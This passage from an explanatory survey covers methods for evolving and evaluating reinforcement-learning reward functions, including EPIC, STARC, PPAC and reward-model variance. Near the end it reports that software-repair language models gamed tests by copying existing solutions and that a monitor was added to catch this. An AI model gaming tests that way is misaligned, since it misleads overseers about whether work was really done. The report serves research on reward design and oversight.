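Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020), in *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*, include reproduction by rewarding an agent for every copy of its genes in the living population. First they define the kinship k(i, j) of agents i and j as the fraction of genes that the two share. While agent i is alive, it receives at each step the reward

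r_t = Σ k(i, j), summed over all agents j alive at the next step.

The sum includes agent i itself. An agent with two living clones and one relative that shares half its genes would receive 1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5 = 3.5. Agents also receive a final reward when they die, equal to the discounted sum of the same quantity over all later steps:

r_final = Σ γ^(t−T) Σ k(i, j), for every step t from the time of death T onwards.

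An agent can therefore gain by leaving its relatives in a good position. Waiting to see what happens to them would slow training, so Abrantes and colleagues estimate the final reward from the surviving relatives' expected returns.

Abrantes and colleagues drop the outer loop to save computation and give every agent the same fixed rule. Selection across generations is also difficult because what helps an agent survive changes as the other agents learn. The rule works only in a simulation, since it requires counting an agent's genes in the rest of its species, which no animal can do. They say that the rule always agrees with evolutionary fitness but isn't guaranteed to be the best reward for a particular learner. This limitation matters because agents rewarded directly for fitness often did worse in Singh and colleagues' experiments than agents with some other reward.

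In the main test, five families lived on a grid. Each agent used one unit of food per step and could attack its neighbours, taking half the stored food of any agent it killed. The agents first learned to survive and to attack everyone they met. As they got better at finding food, they began to reproduce, which brought relatives into contact, and violence within families peaked. Later they learned to recognise and spare their relatives. Finally, old agents that could no longer reproduce began letting younger relatives kill and eat them, a case of kin selection.

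Abrantes and colleagues compared their method with CMA-ES, which evolves the weights of a neural network by trying variations and keeping those that work. Their agents reached larger populations, lived longer and had more offspring. When families from both methods shared a world, the CMA-ES families quickly died out. However, CMA-ES was not designed for worlds where the other agents are also learning. CMA-ES also evolves behaviour directly, so the comparison doesn't show whether a fixed gene-counting reward beats a reward function that evolves. *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) proposes variants of the gene-counting reward, including one that gives 1 for each birth and −1 for each death, weighted by genetic similarity.

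### Prey, predators and inherited rewards

*Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (Kanagawa and Doya, 2025) presents the most detailed simulation of evolving reward functions. An animal cannot learn from its own death, so some fear of predators probably has to be inborn. The paper studies the conditions under which this fear would evolve.

Their agents are discs that move around a walled square. Up to 450 prey eat food that appears at random places, and up to 50 larger predators eat the prey. Each agent has an energy level e. For prey, it changes at each step by

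Δe = n − c_a‖f‖ − c_b,

where n is the number of food items eaten, ‖f‖ is the force the agent uses to move, and c_a and c_b set the costs of moving and of staying alive. Predators pay similar costs, and gain 60% of the energy of any prey they eat.

Energy and age determine an agent's chance of dying at each step, which Kanagawa and Doya call the hazard:

h(t, e) = κ_h(1 − 1/(1 + α_e exp(−β_h e))) + α_t exp(β_t t).

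Here t is the agent's age, and κ_h, α_e, β_h, α_t and β_t are constants. The first term grows as energy runs low, and the second grows with age. The published formula multiplies the two terms, but with the listed constants that would make such deaths almost impossible, and the pair's earlier model adds them. An agent also dies if its energy falls below zero. The chance of giving birth at each step is

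b(e) = κ_b / (1 + exp(ζ − β_b e)),

which rises with energy, κ_b, ζ and β_b again being constants.

With the listed constants, a young prey with 10 units of energy has about a 1 in 37,000 chance of dying at each step. With 30 units the chance falls to about 1 in 1.1 million, which is also roughly its chance of giving birth. So a prey has to stay above about 30 units to be more likely to reproduce than to die, even before counting predators. Together these formulas determine which behaviours help a prey survive and reproduce, although none of them includes a term for fear or any other behaviour.

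Energy is separate from reward. Each agent learns from

r = w_eat n + 0.01 w_act ‖f‖/F + 0.1 w_prey s_prey + 0.1 w_pred s_pred,

where F is the greatest possible force, and s_prey and s_pred measure how close the nearest visible prey and predator are, from 0 (out of range) to 1 (touching). The four weights w are what evolves. A prey with a negative w_pred loses reward whenever it sees a predator nearby, which Kanagawa and Doya treat as fear. If w_pred is positive, seeing a predator is rewarding.

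A newborn inherits its single parent's four weights with random changes, most of them small but a few large. Its neural network starts out random, so it has to learn to move, eat and escape from scratch, guided only by the inherited weights. The first agents had weights close to zero. Each simulation ran for 10.24 million steps, enough for around 500 generations of prey and 50 of predators. Kanagawa and Doya ran the standard setting with five random seeds.

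The reward for eating became clearly positive in both species. Fear was less consistent. In three of the runs, most prey evolved a negative weight for seeing predators, but in the other two, most evolved a positive one. In those two runs, prey also found it strongly rewarding to see each other. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that staying in groups protected the prey well enough to make individual fear less necessary.

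They looked for support in one run where the prey split into two lineages after about 5 million steps. Prey in one lineage mostly liked seeing predators and stayed in larger groups. Prey in the other, more fearful lineage were more solitary and turned away more sharply when a predator came close. The two coexisted for millions of steps, until the fearful lineage became the larger one between 8 and 9 million steps. Ranking the reward functions by lineage size at 7 million steps would therefore have given the opposite order to ranking them at 9 million.

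Kanagawa and Doya then varied the food supply and the size of the predators' mouths, and in one experiment replaced the predators with fixed pitfalls that drained 10 units of energy from an agent on contact.

| Setting | Runs kept | Rewards that evolved in the prey |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5 of 5 | Seeing predators was mostly negative in three runs, mostly positive in two |
| Predators with large mouths | 5 of 6 | Seeing predators was more negative, seeing other prey more positive |
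| Less food | 5 of 6 | Fear was similar to standard, but more prey disliked company |
| More food | 5 of 13 | Seeing predators was positive for most prey |
| Pitfalls instead of predators | 5 of 7 | Seeing pitfalls was positive in every run kept |

Kanagawa and Doya were surprised that agents evolved to like pitfalls. Agents ate the food in safer places first, so the remaining food tended to be around the pitfalls, and agents that went there found more to eat. Many died nearby, but some survived three or four falls. Liking pitfalls was therefore a dangerous but reasonable way to get enough food to reproduce. Kanagawa and Doya conclude that fear probably depends on predators that move, kill and multiply. The experiment doesn't show which of these causes matters, because the pitfalls differed from predators in all three respects and also changed where the food was.

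Kanagawa and Doya left out runs that ended in extinction, so the "runs kept" column is lower than the number they ran. With more food, they discarded eight of the 13 runs. The weights in the table come only from populations that survived, so they don't show how often evolution produces reward functions that let a population survive. The discarded runs are some of the most informative for a method that judges reward functions by survival.

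In one of these runs, predators with large mouths evolved strong rewards for eating and for seeing prey, the prey population collapsed, and the predators died out after 2 million steps. In most of the surviving runs with large mouths, the predators' reward for eating became negative. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that this kept them from wiping out their prey. A person reading the code of a predator's reward function would almost certainly think that a penalty for eating was a mistake.

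### Rewards for movement and for poison

*Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (Kanagawa and Doya, 2024), an earlier paper by the same pair, studied a simpler world with food but no predators. At first, only two reward weights could evolve, one for eating and one for the effort of moving. Kanagawa and Doya expected the movement weight to become negative, like fatigue, because moving uses energy. The food weight became strongly positive in all five runs. The movement weight became slightly negative in three runs and strongly positive in the other two, where agents were rewarded for moving even when it wasted energy.

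They suspect that a reward for moving helps newborns, which know nothing and might otherwise sit still until they starve. The same reward becomes a handicap once an agent has learned to find food. A reward function that stays fixed for life has to serve both stages, and more than one compromise seems to work. When the food moved from corner to corner, the movement weight became mostly negative in all five runs.

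The results were even less predictable for foods that mattered less. In a world with both normal food and a kind that gave only a fifth as much energy, the weight for the poorer food ranged from negative to positive across runs. In a world with poison, which reduced an agent's energy, most runs produced a positive weight for eating the poison. The agents survived anyway because they valued normal food more and got enough of it. Scoring by survival seems to leave a reward largely to chance unless an agent's life depends on it.

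Strong selection also depends on the right level of difficulty. When food was plentiful or always appeared in the middle, the weights hardly evolved, because agents survived whatever their rewards were. When life was too hard, populations died out. Doubling the energy agents used to move drove all ten test populations to extinction within about a million steps, and doubling the energy they used to stay alive did so to nine of ten. Kanagawa and Doya chose rates of energy use at which none of the ten died out. People therefore still adjusted the world until evolution worked in it, even though they never told the agents what success was.

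### Parents that revise the rewards they pass on

Kanagawa and Doya's simulations change the reward function at random, whereas Bailey's algorithm, RULE (Reward Updating through Learning and Expectation), bases the changes on the parent's own life. The agents, called Ents, live in a three-dimensional world with plants to eat. At first they can live for up to 200 seconds of simulated time. They receive rewards for eating, having offspring and gaining any of four "currencies" (one is coins lying on the ground), and a penalty for pain. A coefficient sets the size of each reward or penalty, and RULE can change every coefficient except the one for pain.

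An Ent inherits two things for each reward from its mother: the coefficient, and the total that an Ent of a given age can expect to have collected. When it becomes a mother itself, the algorithm compares what it has collected with what it expected:

- If it has collected more, its offspring inherit a slightly higher coefficient and a higher expectation.
- If it has collected less, its offspring inherit a slightly lower coefficient and a lower expectation.

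The algorithm never checks whether the behaviour was good for the Ent. A mother who collected an unusual number of coins passes on a greater liking for coins, even if collecting them nearly killed her. The number of births corrects this, because Ents that waste time on coins have fewer offspring. Most newborns therefore come from mothers who collected fewer coins, and the average coefficient for coins falls. Bailey compares this to a majority vote. The comparison fits because all the Ents share one policy, which learns from all their rewards, whereas each of Kanagawa and Doya's agents learns alone.

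The main test made a harmless habit, collecting coins, deadly by steadily increasing the supply of coins. Bailey first trained the Ents with a coin coefficient of 0.3, the same as for eating, in a world where 10 coins appeared every 10 seconds. Coins were useless, but collecting them took little time. In preliminary runs with a fixed policy, populations were safe with up to 30 coins per 10 seconds and always died out with 50 or more, because the Ents spent too much time collecting. In the test, the supply reached 107 coins per 10 seconds after 10,000 seconds, or 150 in a faster version, and kept rising.

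| Condition | Populations surviving, slower rise | Populations surviving, faster rise |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rewards, no further learning | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Fixed rewards, continued learning | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| RULE, continued learning | 8 of 10 | 10 of 12 |
| RULE, continued learning, evolving bodies | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

With fixed rewards, continued learning never prevented extinction, but under the slower rise it delayed extinction from about 6,200 seconds to 10,000 on average. Letting the Ents' bodies evolve did not prevent extinction either. With RULE, the coin coefficient fell from 0.3 to about 0.03 or 0.04 in the populations that survived. These Ents still picked up nearby coins but no longer neglected food or mates to do so.

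Bailey then gave the coins real effects. When coins were "vitamins" that supplied energy and made reproduction more likely, the coin coefficient rose to its maximum of 1, the reward for eating fell, and all 12 populations survived. When coins were a weak poison and their supply rose slowly, they lost nearly all their reward, and 9 of 12 populations survived. When the poison was stronger and the supply rose faster, none of the 12 populations survived, because the Ents died faster than their rewards could change.

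In another experiment, Ents that had never seen coins started with a coin coefficient of 0.001. When useless coins appeared, the coefficient stayed near zero. When vitamins appeared instead, it began to rise after about 2,000 seconds and reached its maximum by about 15,000. RULE could therefore activate a previously inactive reward, provided that the reward function already included a term for it.

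These tests are good evidence against fixed rewards in a changing world, though Bailey deliberately set the coin reward high so that the fixed version would do badly. They are weaker evidence for RULE itself, because in the conditions without RULE, the Ents' bodies evolved but their reward coefficients did not. A population whose coefficients mutated at random, as in Kanagawa and Doya's work, might also have learned to ignore coins. The tests did not include such a population, so it is unclear how much of the success came from parents passing on their experience.

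Bailey also looked for reward hacking, since the policy might find ways to raise the coefficients and collect more reward. Under constant conditions, the coefficients did not rise steadily. When bodies could evolve and the coin supply rose slowly, the Ents became smaller and shorter-lived, with their maximum mass falling from 25 to about 14 and their maximum lifespan from 200 seconds to about 118. The population survived, grew very large and eventually collected coins as fast as they appeared.

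For the same reason, Bailey warns against inferring a population's goals from its evolved rewards. The reward for eating might rise to its maximum because heavy eating starves out a rival species competing for space. An observer might then wrongly conclude that food itself was what mattered. An evolved reward function can therefore succeed without anyone being able to explain why.

RULE and the simulations by Kanagawa and Doya only adjust numbers in a formula that a person wrote, so they can't reward anything the formula leaves out. *Habitats* (2026) removes this restriction by evolving whole reward functions written as Python programs, which can also keep track of what happened earlier in a run. Each program is paired with the policy trained on it. Surviving pairs enter the next generation with their policies unchanged, while each new program gets a fresh policy to train. The environment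 and the training procedure stay fixed, so only the reward programs evolve.

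## Checking a reward function's rankings against a reference

Task results and survival both test a reward function through the agents it produces. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) argue in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that such tests can fail a sound reward function because the learning algorithm trained badly, or pass a faulty one because its faults have no effect in the test environment. Suppose a delivery robot's owner wants it to leave parcels at the customer's door, with a neighbour if it can't reach the door, and in the street only as a last resort. A reward function that ranks the street above the neighbour produces perfect deliveries as long as the robot can reach the door, but if the customer's gate is locked, the robot leaves the parcel in the street.

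Evaluators can instead calculate the rewards a function would give in many situations, including ones no trained agent has visited, and compare them with a stored reference. This measures how closely the function matches the reference, but not how useful it is for training an agent.

### Why raw rewards are not comparable

When the reference is itself a reward function, subtracting one function from the other does not show whether they rank behaviours the same way, as Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) explain in *STARC*. Rescaling a function can make the differences enormous without changing its ranking. Conversely, a function that gives a reward of 0.001 for a meal is numerically very close to one that gives −0.001, although the two rank behaviours in opposite orders.

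Potential shaping, the kind of extra reward that Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999, causes a less obvious problem. The designer picks any function Φ that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state. The shaped reward for taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′ is

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over a long trajectory, the added rewards sum to

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + … = −Φ(s₀).

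Every potential except that of the starting state appears twice with opposite signs and cancels. All trajectories from the same start therefore gain or lose the same amount, and their order doesn't change. Candidate B in the food example breaks this rule because it doesn't penalize moving away from the food. A properly shaped version (without discounting) would subtract 0.01 for each such move, so pacing back and forth would add no net reward.

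Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward changes the best policy for some reward function in some environment. A fair comparison must therefore ignore differences in shaping and scale but count any other difference that could matter in a new environment.

### EPIC

Gleave and colleagues' measure, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), removes the effects of shaping and scale in turn. It begins by converting each reward function to a canonical form:

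C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + 𝔼[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

The capital letters S, S′ and A stand for two states and an action picked independently at random, and 𝔼 is the average over those picks. To see what the formula does, add shaping with potential Φ to R, and let m be the average potential of a random state. Each part then changes as follows:

| Part of the canonical form | Average change due to shaping |
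|---|---|
| R(s, a, s′) | γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) |
| γR(s′, A, S′) | γ²m − γΦ(s′) |
| −R(s, A, S′) | Φ(s) − γm |
| −γR(S, A, S′) | γm − γ²m |

The changes add up to zero, so a reward function and all its shaped versions have the same canonical form.

The evaluator then takes a large sample of transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the state that follows, and calculates the Pearson correlation ρ between the two canonical forms across the sample. A correlation stays the same when all the rewards in one function grow by the same factor, which deals with scale. Finally, the correlation gives a distance:

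D = √((1 − ρ) / 2).

Equivalent reward functions have a distance of 0, uncorrelated ones about 0.71, and exact opposites 1.

In one of Gleave and colleagues' examples, two reward functions for a three-by-three grid have an EPIC distance of 0.27. They have the same best policy as long as every move succeeds, so anyone watching the trained agents might conclude that the functions are equivalent. One of them includes a cliff with a reward of −4. If the floor is slippery, the best policy under that function accepts a small penalty to walk further from the edge.

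Gleave and colleagues also prove a link between this distance and the agent's behaviour. For a reference R_A and a candidate R_B,

regret ≤ 16K‖R_A‖₂ D / (1 − γ).

Regret here is the return, measured by the reference, that an agent loses by following the best policy for the candidate instead of the best policy for the reference. ‖R_A‖₂ is the overall size of the reference's rewards. K is at least 1 and grows as the sample's coverage of the two policies' transitions gets worse. The bound applies even in untested environments, provided that the sample covers what happens there. But it is very loose. With γ at 0.99 and K at 1, the constants multiply the distance by 1,600, so the theorem is mainly useful for guaranteeing that regret disappears as the distance approaches zero.

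The main experiment used a simulated maze in which an agent has to get around a wall to reach a goal. Gleave and colleagues fitted four reward functions to data generated with the true one. They also wrote a fifth, Mirage, to make the measure fail. Mirage matches the true reward everywhere except near one remote spot, where it gives a higher reward than at the goal. The researchers calculated each function's distance from the true reward using transitions from random actions, from an expert, and from a mixture of the two. They then trained new agents on each function, in the original maze and in one with the wall moved.

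| Reward function | Distance (random) | Distance (expert) | Distance (mixture) | True return, original maze | True return, altered maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Fitted to known rewards | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Fitted to preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Inferred from demonstrations (states only) | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
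| Inferred from demonstrations (states and actions) | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

Among the four fitted functions, a small distance predicted a good return in both mazes, whichever sample the researchers used. For Mirage, however, the result depended on the sample. With random actions, Mirage was closer to the true reward than any fitted function was, and with expert transitions it was indistinguishable from the true reward. Only the mixture revealed its flaw, because the agents in that sample often got past the wall and then wandered around.

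The two reward functions inferred from demonstrations support Gleave and colleagues' case against judging a reward function by an agent's behaviour. The inference method trains an agent alongside each function, and these agents did well, with returns of −5.4 and −5.1. An evaluator who watched them would have approved both functions, but new agents trained on the same functions did about as badly as those trained on Mirage.

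EPIC distances also obey the triangle inequality, which helps when consulting the true reward takes a lot of resources. Researchers can build a stand-in once and compare every candidate with it. A candidate's distance from the true reward is then at most its distance from the stand-in plus the stand-in's distance from the true reward.

### STARC and the proof against EPIC

Skalse and colleagues object that EPIC treats some equivalent reward functions as different. Suppose an action moves an agent left or right with equal probability. One reward function gives a reward of 1 for ending up on the left and 0 for the right, and another gives 0.5 for either. The action's average reward is the same under both, so they lead to the same choices. Skalse and colleagues call this kind of change S′-redistribution. Skalse and Abate had earlier proved that two reward functions rank all policies identically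 in a given environment exactly when they differ only by shaping, positive scaling and S′-redistribution. Rewards for transitions that can never happen in that environment therefore don't affect the ranking.

STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of measures that removes all of these differences in three steps:

1. **Canonicalise.** Convert each reward function to a standard form c(R) that is unaffected by shaping and redistribution. One option is c(R)(s, a, s′) = 𝔼[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)]. S′ is now the next state as the environment actually produces it, and V(s) is the return that some fixed policy, such as acting at random, would collect from state s.
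2. **Normalise.** Divide c(R) by its overall size, so that scale no longer matters. If c(R) is zero everywhere, leave it at zero.
3. **Measure.** Calculate the distance between the two results, for example the ordinary straight-line distance.

Skalse and colleagues set two requirements for a good measure. Let J₁(π) be the expected return of policy π under the reference R₁, and let d be the distance between R₁ and a candidate R₂. The measure is sound if there is a constant U such that, whenever the candidate ranks policy π₂ at least as high as π₁,

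J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d.

The left side is the regret from switching to π₂ based on the candidate's ranking, and the bracket is the gap between the best and worst returns possible under the reference. A measure is complete if there is also a positive constant L such that, for any two reward functions, some switch of this kind causes a regret of at least L × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d. A small distance therefore guarantees low regret if the measure is sound, while a large distance means that high regret is possible if the measure is complete. Every STARC measure is both sound and complete, and any other measure with both properties must agree with STARC up to constant factors.

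EPIC is not sound, which can be proved with a counterexample. Suppose one reward function is the exact opposite of another, so the best policy for one is the worst for the other and regret is as high as it can be. Shrinking both functions to a tiny fraction of their size doesn't change the regret, because regret is defined relative to the range of possible returns. The next step is to add the same large reward to both functions, chosen so that it has no effect on policies in this environment. In the food world, this could be a reward for jumping from one corner of the grid to the opposite corner in a single step, which no agent can do. The shared reward now dominates the correlation, so the EPIC distance falls towards zero even though one function still rewards meals and the other still punishes them.

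This does not contradict Gleave and colleagues' theorem, because their bound grows with the overall size of the rewards, and the reward for the impossible jump makes that size very large. Skalse and colleagues argue that the loss should be compared with what an agent could actually gain. That seems the better standard, because an agent that misses the only available meal loses all the reward it could have obtained, however large the reward for the jump.

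EPIC is not complete either. For example, two reward functions might reward only one action in one state, with one giving a larger reward if the action leads left and the other if it leads right. In any environment, both rank policies by how often and how early they take that action in that state, yet the EPIC distance between the two reward functions is above zero.

STARC avoids these problems by accounting for how a particular environment responds to actions, so its guarantees hold only for that environment. Skalse and colleagues don't consider this a serious limitation, because an evaluator can sample transitions from the environment where the agent will be used. But in the delivery robot example, nobody sampled a world with a locked gate. Rewards for impossible transitions are harmless until something makes those transitions possible, and EPIC was designed for that case.

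In tests on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, the correlation between distance and regret was 0.778 for EPIC and 0.856 for the STARC measure most similar to EPIC. Distance is harder to measure in larger environments, because evaluators have to estimate it from samples. In a simulated robot arm, the STARC distance between a reward function and a shaped copy of it should have been 0 but was estimated at 0.90, compared with 1.71 for the exact opposite of the original function. Skalse and colleagues note that the estimates still put the five reward functions tested in the expected order.

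### Comparing returns with preferences

EPIC and STARC both need a trusted reward function, which most designers don't have. Muslimani and colleagues replace it with preferences. An expert says which trajectory is better in each of a number of pairs, and the evaluator orders the same pairs by their returns under the candidate. The trajectory alignment coefficient measures how well the two agree:

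σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀)).

P is the number of pairs that the expert and the candidate put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only under the candidate, and Y₀ is the number tied only under the expert. The coefficient runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement.

Among four 1,000-step runs in the food world, for example, the designer prefers those with more meals and has no preference between two runs without any.

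| Run | Meals | Return under A | Return under B | Return under C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eats throughout | 90 | 90 | 99.1 | 90 |
| Eats three meals, then stands still | 3 | 3 | 3.3 | 3 |
| Paces far from the food | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Waits beside the food | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 990 |

Four runs make six pairs. Candidate B agrees with the designer on four of them and disagrees on one, because it ranks pacing above eating three meals. The designer ranks the remaining pair, pacing and waiting, equally, but B does not. So P = 4, Q = 1, X₀ = 0 and Y₀ = 1, and the coefficient is 3 / √(5 × 6), or about 0.55. Candidate A agrees on every pair, including the tie, and scores 1. Candidate C gets three pairs right and two wrong, which gives about 0.18.

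C's score is positive even though an agent trained on C never eats, because the coefficient gives every pair equal weight while training pushes the agent towards whichever behaviour has the highest return. The choice of runs matters even more. Without the run that waits beside the food, C would agree with the designer on every remaining pair and score 1. Muslimani and colleagues therefore recommend a varied set of trajectories, and suggest collecting them from agents partly trained on different reward functions. In the hungry-thirsty world, scores based on 12 trajectories correlated strongly with scores based on 1,200.

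In their 2025 user study, 11 reinforcement learning practitioners chose between pairs of reward functions for a small version of that world. They could consult a ranking of 12 trajectories that was presented as an expert's, though the researchers had generated it from the task's own success measure. When participants saw only the reward functions and the ranking, they picked the reward function that trained better agents 65% of the time. This rose to 93% when they also saw the coefficient, and to 95% when they saw both the coefficient and a chart of the two rankings. However, the researchers had deliberately chosen reward functions that are hard to compare by eye, so the improvement may be smaller in ordinary work.

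In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) gave another 11 practitioners the harder task of setting eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a game in which a spacecraft has to touch down between two flags. All of them saw the returns for 15 pairs of landings that an expert had compared, and six also saw the coefficient after every change to the weights. Agents trained on those six participants' final reward functions landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for agents trained on the other five participants' functions. The difference was statistically significant, but the groups were tiny and the standard errors were close to 20 percentage points. Even with the coefficient, participants changed the weights 44 times on average.

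The same paper therefore has a program do the adjusting. The coefficient counts pairs, so a small change in a weight usually has no effect on it, and a learning algorithm can't tell which way to go. Soft-TAC, a smooth version, replaces the count with the average over all pairs of

y × tanh(α(G₁ − G₂)),

where G₁ and G₂ are the two returns, y is 1 if the expert prefers trajectory 1 and −1 otherwise, and α controls how sharply the function distinguishes small differences. As α grows, the average approaches the original coefficient. The curve flattens when the candidate strongly disagrees with the expert, so a few mistaken preferences have little influence.

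On Lunar Lander, reward functions learned this way led to a 70% success rate, compared with 50% for the standard method of fitting preferences, but the difference was not statistically significant. The results were clearer in Gran Turismo, where the researchers preferred whichever recorded lap was faster. Agents trained on the Soft-TAC reward averaged 270.7 seconds per lap, versus 277.7 for the standard method and 276.0 for the default reward.

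### Building a ranking from demonstrations

Preferences between a good and a bad trajectory may be too coarse to separate a good candidate from a mediocre one. Wang, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment*, fill in the steps between them. Their method, PPAC (Policy Preference Alignment Coefficient), starts with pairs of trajectories from the same starting state, one by an expert and one by a weaker agent, and turns them into a ranked sequence of policies:

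1. From the expert's trajectories, estimate Q_E(s, a), the return from taking action a in state s and letting the expert take over afterwards.
2. Train a policy to imitate the weaker trajectories. This is the bottom of the sequence.
3. Make actions more likely if Q_E rates them above the current policy's average, and less likely if it rates them below. The new probabilities are proportional to π(a | s) × exp(Â(s, a) / α), where Â is the difference from that average and α sets the size of the change.
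4. Repeat until the policy matches the expert, and keep a selection of policies along the way.

Wang and colleagues prove that each round improves the policy if the estimate of Q_E is exact, so the order of the policies is known without anyone comparing them. To score a candidate reward function, the evaluator runs each policy several times from each starting state. For each state, the evaluator ranks the policies by their average return under the candidate and calculates the Spearman correlation with the known order. The PPAC score is the average of these correlations. With five policies, swapping two neighbours lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.9, and reversing the order gives −1. The evaluator builds the sequence of policies once and uses it for every candidate.

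The researchers tested PPAC on DoorKey, a grid world in which an agent needs a key to get through a door, and HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. For each task they prepared five reward functions of decreasing quality.

| Reward function | Trajectory alignment coefficient, both tasks | PPAC, DoorKey | PPAC, HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| True reward with shaping | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
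| Small bonus for an unrelated goal | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Large bonus for an unrelated goal | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Constant (DoorKey) or random (HalfCheetah) | −1.00 | −0.94 | −0.93 |

PPAC ranked all five rewards correctly, while the trajectory alignment coefficient identified only the useless one. The comparison is a little unfair to the coefficient, because every pair of trajectories it was given compared an expert with a much weaker agent. It might have done better with the varied trajectories that Muslimani and colleagues recommend. PPAC's advantage seems to come more from using intermediate policies than from the choice of correlation. STARC also had trouble in this test, even though it had access to the true reward. On HalfCheetah, it estimated a larger distance from the true reward for the shaped reward than for the reward with a small unrelated bonus.

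Wang and colleagues note that PPAC becomes unreliable when there are too few demonstrations to estimate Q_E well, and that a high score validates a candidate only for the kinds of behaviour in the data. The second limitation is serious for detecting reward hacking, because test cases built from good behaviour are unlikely to include the strange behaviour that a bad reward function encourages. For example, a sequence of agents from a clumsy eater to an expert contains none that waits beside the food, so candidate C could get a high score.

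### Scoring generated unit tests

When a language model learns to write programs, unit tests often serve as the reward function. Each test runs the program on some input and checks the output. Another language model can write the tests, which then need scoring too. *RLAnything* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses verified solutions as the reference.

For each programming task, one model writes 32 solutions and another writes 32 tests. A solution counts as verified if it passes all the trusted tests that come with the dataset, and as faulty otherwise. A generated test counts as correct if every verified solution passes it. Its score is then

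- the number of faulty solutions that fail it, if the test is correct;
- minus the number of faulty solutions that pass it, if the test is incorrect.

Suppose 10 solutions are verified and 22 are faulty. A correct test, meaning one that accepts all 10 verified solutions, scores 15 if it rejects 15 of the faulty ones. A test that accepts every program is also correct, but it scores 0 because it rejects no faulty solutions. A test that rejects a verified solution and accepts 12 faulty ones scores −12. These scores are used to train the model that writes the tests, and the model that writes the solutions is trained at the same time.

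This made the tests much more accurate, but the programs improved only slightly compared with a version that kept the test-writing model fixed.

| Benchmark | Correct tests, fixed test writer | Correct tests, trained test writer | Correct programs, fixed test writer | Correct programs, trained test writer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 27.8% | 73.3% | 38.8% | 40.0% |
| LiveCodeBench | 35.7% | 81.4% | 31.4% | 31.7% |
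| CodeContests | 43.8% | 86.0% | 25.8% | 26.5% |

Part of the explanation may be that the trusted tests already provided much of what the programming model needed to learn. Even so, the proportion of correct tests roughly doubled or more on every benchmark, while coding accuracy never rose by more than 1.2 percentage points.

### Accurate rewards that teach badly

Razin and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, give a more general reason why a reward function can agree closely with the reference and still be of little use for training. During training, a language model writes several answers to a question, and the algorithm makes the answers with higher rewards more likely. If all the answers get nearly the same reward, the rewards provide little signal for updating the model. Razin and colleagues prove that training is slow whenever the reward varies little across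 the language model's own answers, however accurately the reward model ranks them.

Suppose four answers, from worst to best, get rewards of 0.500, 0.501, 0.502 and 0.503 from one reward model and 0, 0.6, 0.5 and 1 from another. The first model ranks the answers perfectly and the second swaps the middle two, but the second model's rewards have about 100,000 times the variance. Despite its error, the second model may well be better for training. Candidate A in the food example is an extreme case of low variance, since it gives an agent that has not yet found any food the same reward for everything it does.

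A reward model may give very different rewards to excellent and terrible answers but nearly equal rewards to the mediocre answers that a particular language model produces. The same reward model can therefore be effective for training one language model but not another, as Razin and colleagues point out. Scaling up the rewards does not always solve this. EPIC and STARC discard scale, and the trajectory alignment coefficient and PPAC use only the order of the rewards, so none of them can detect the problem.

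A reward function can also rank solutions correctly within each task and still be a poor filter for training data. Developers often use rewards to decide which examples to keep, and this requires a cut-off that means the same thing for every task. Suppose a reward function gives 0.9 to a correct solution and 0.8 to a wrong one on an easy task, and 0.4 to a correct solution and 0.3 to a wrong one on a hard task. It ranks both pairs correctly, but a cut-off of 0.5 keeps the wrong solution to the easy task and discards the correct solution to the hard one.

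Pass-or-fail tests avoid this problem, but a solution can pass without being good. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the team behind the Qwen language models, examines this for models that repair real software. Some tests had little to do with the task description, and some required the program to reproduce a spelling mistake. The models also cheated by looking up existing solutions. In one set of training runs, 72.3% of the attempts that involved this passed the tests, compared with 60.0% of all attempts. A filter that kept every passing attempt would therefore have kept a larger share of the copied work than of the rest.

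The Qwen team added an AI judge to remove badly specified tasks and a monitor to catch cheating. On three versions of a standard benchmark, the share of tasks the model solved by cheating then fell from 28.6% to 0.6%, while the share it solved honestly rose from 40.2% to 60.5%. For long software projects, where no set of tests covers everything the user wants, the team had another AI agent inspect the finished code and used its verdicts to select training data. Models trained on this data did better than models trained on the same amount of randomly chosen data. Beating random selection is a weak test, though, and it doesn't show how many bad examples the agent let through.

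## Letting an AI model set or apply the criterion

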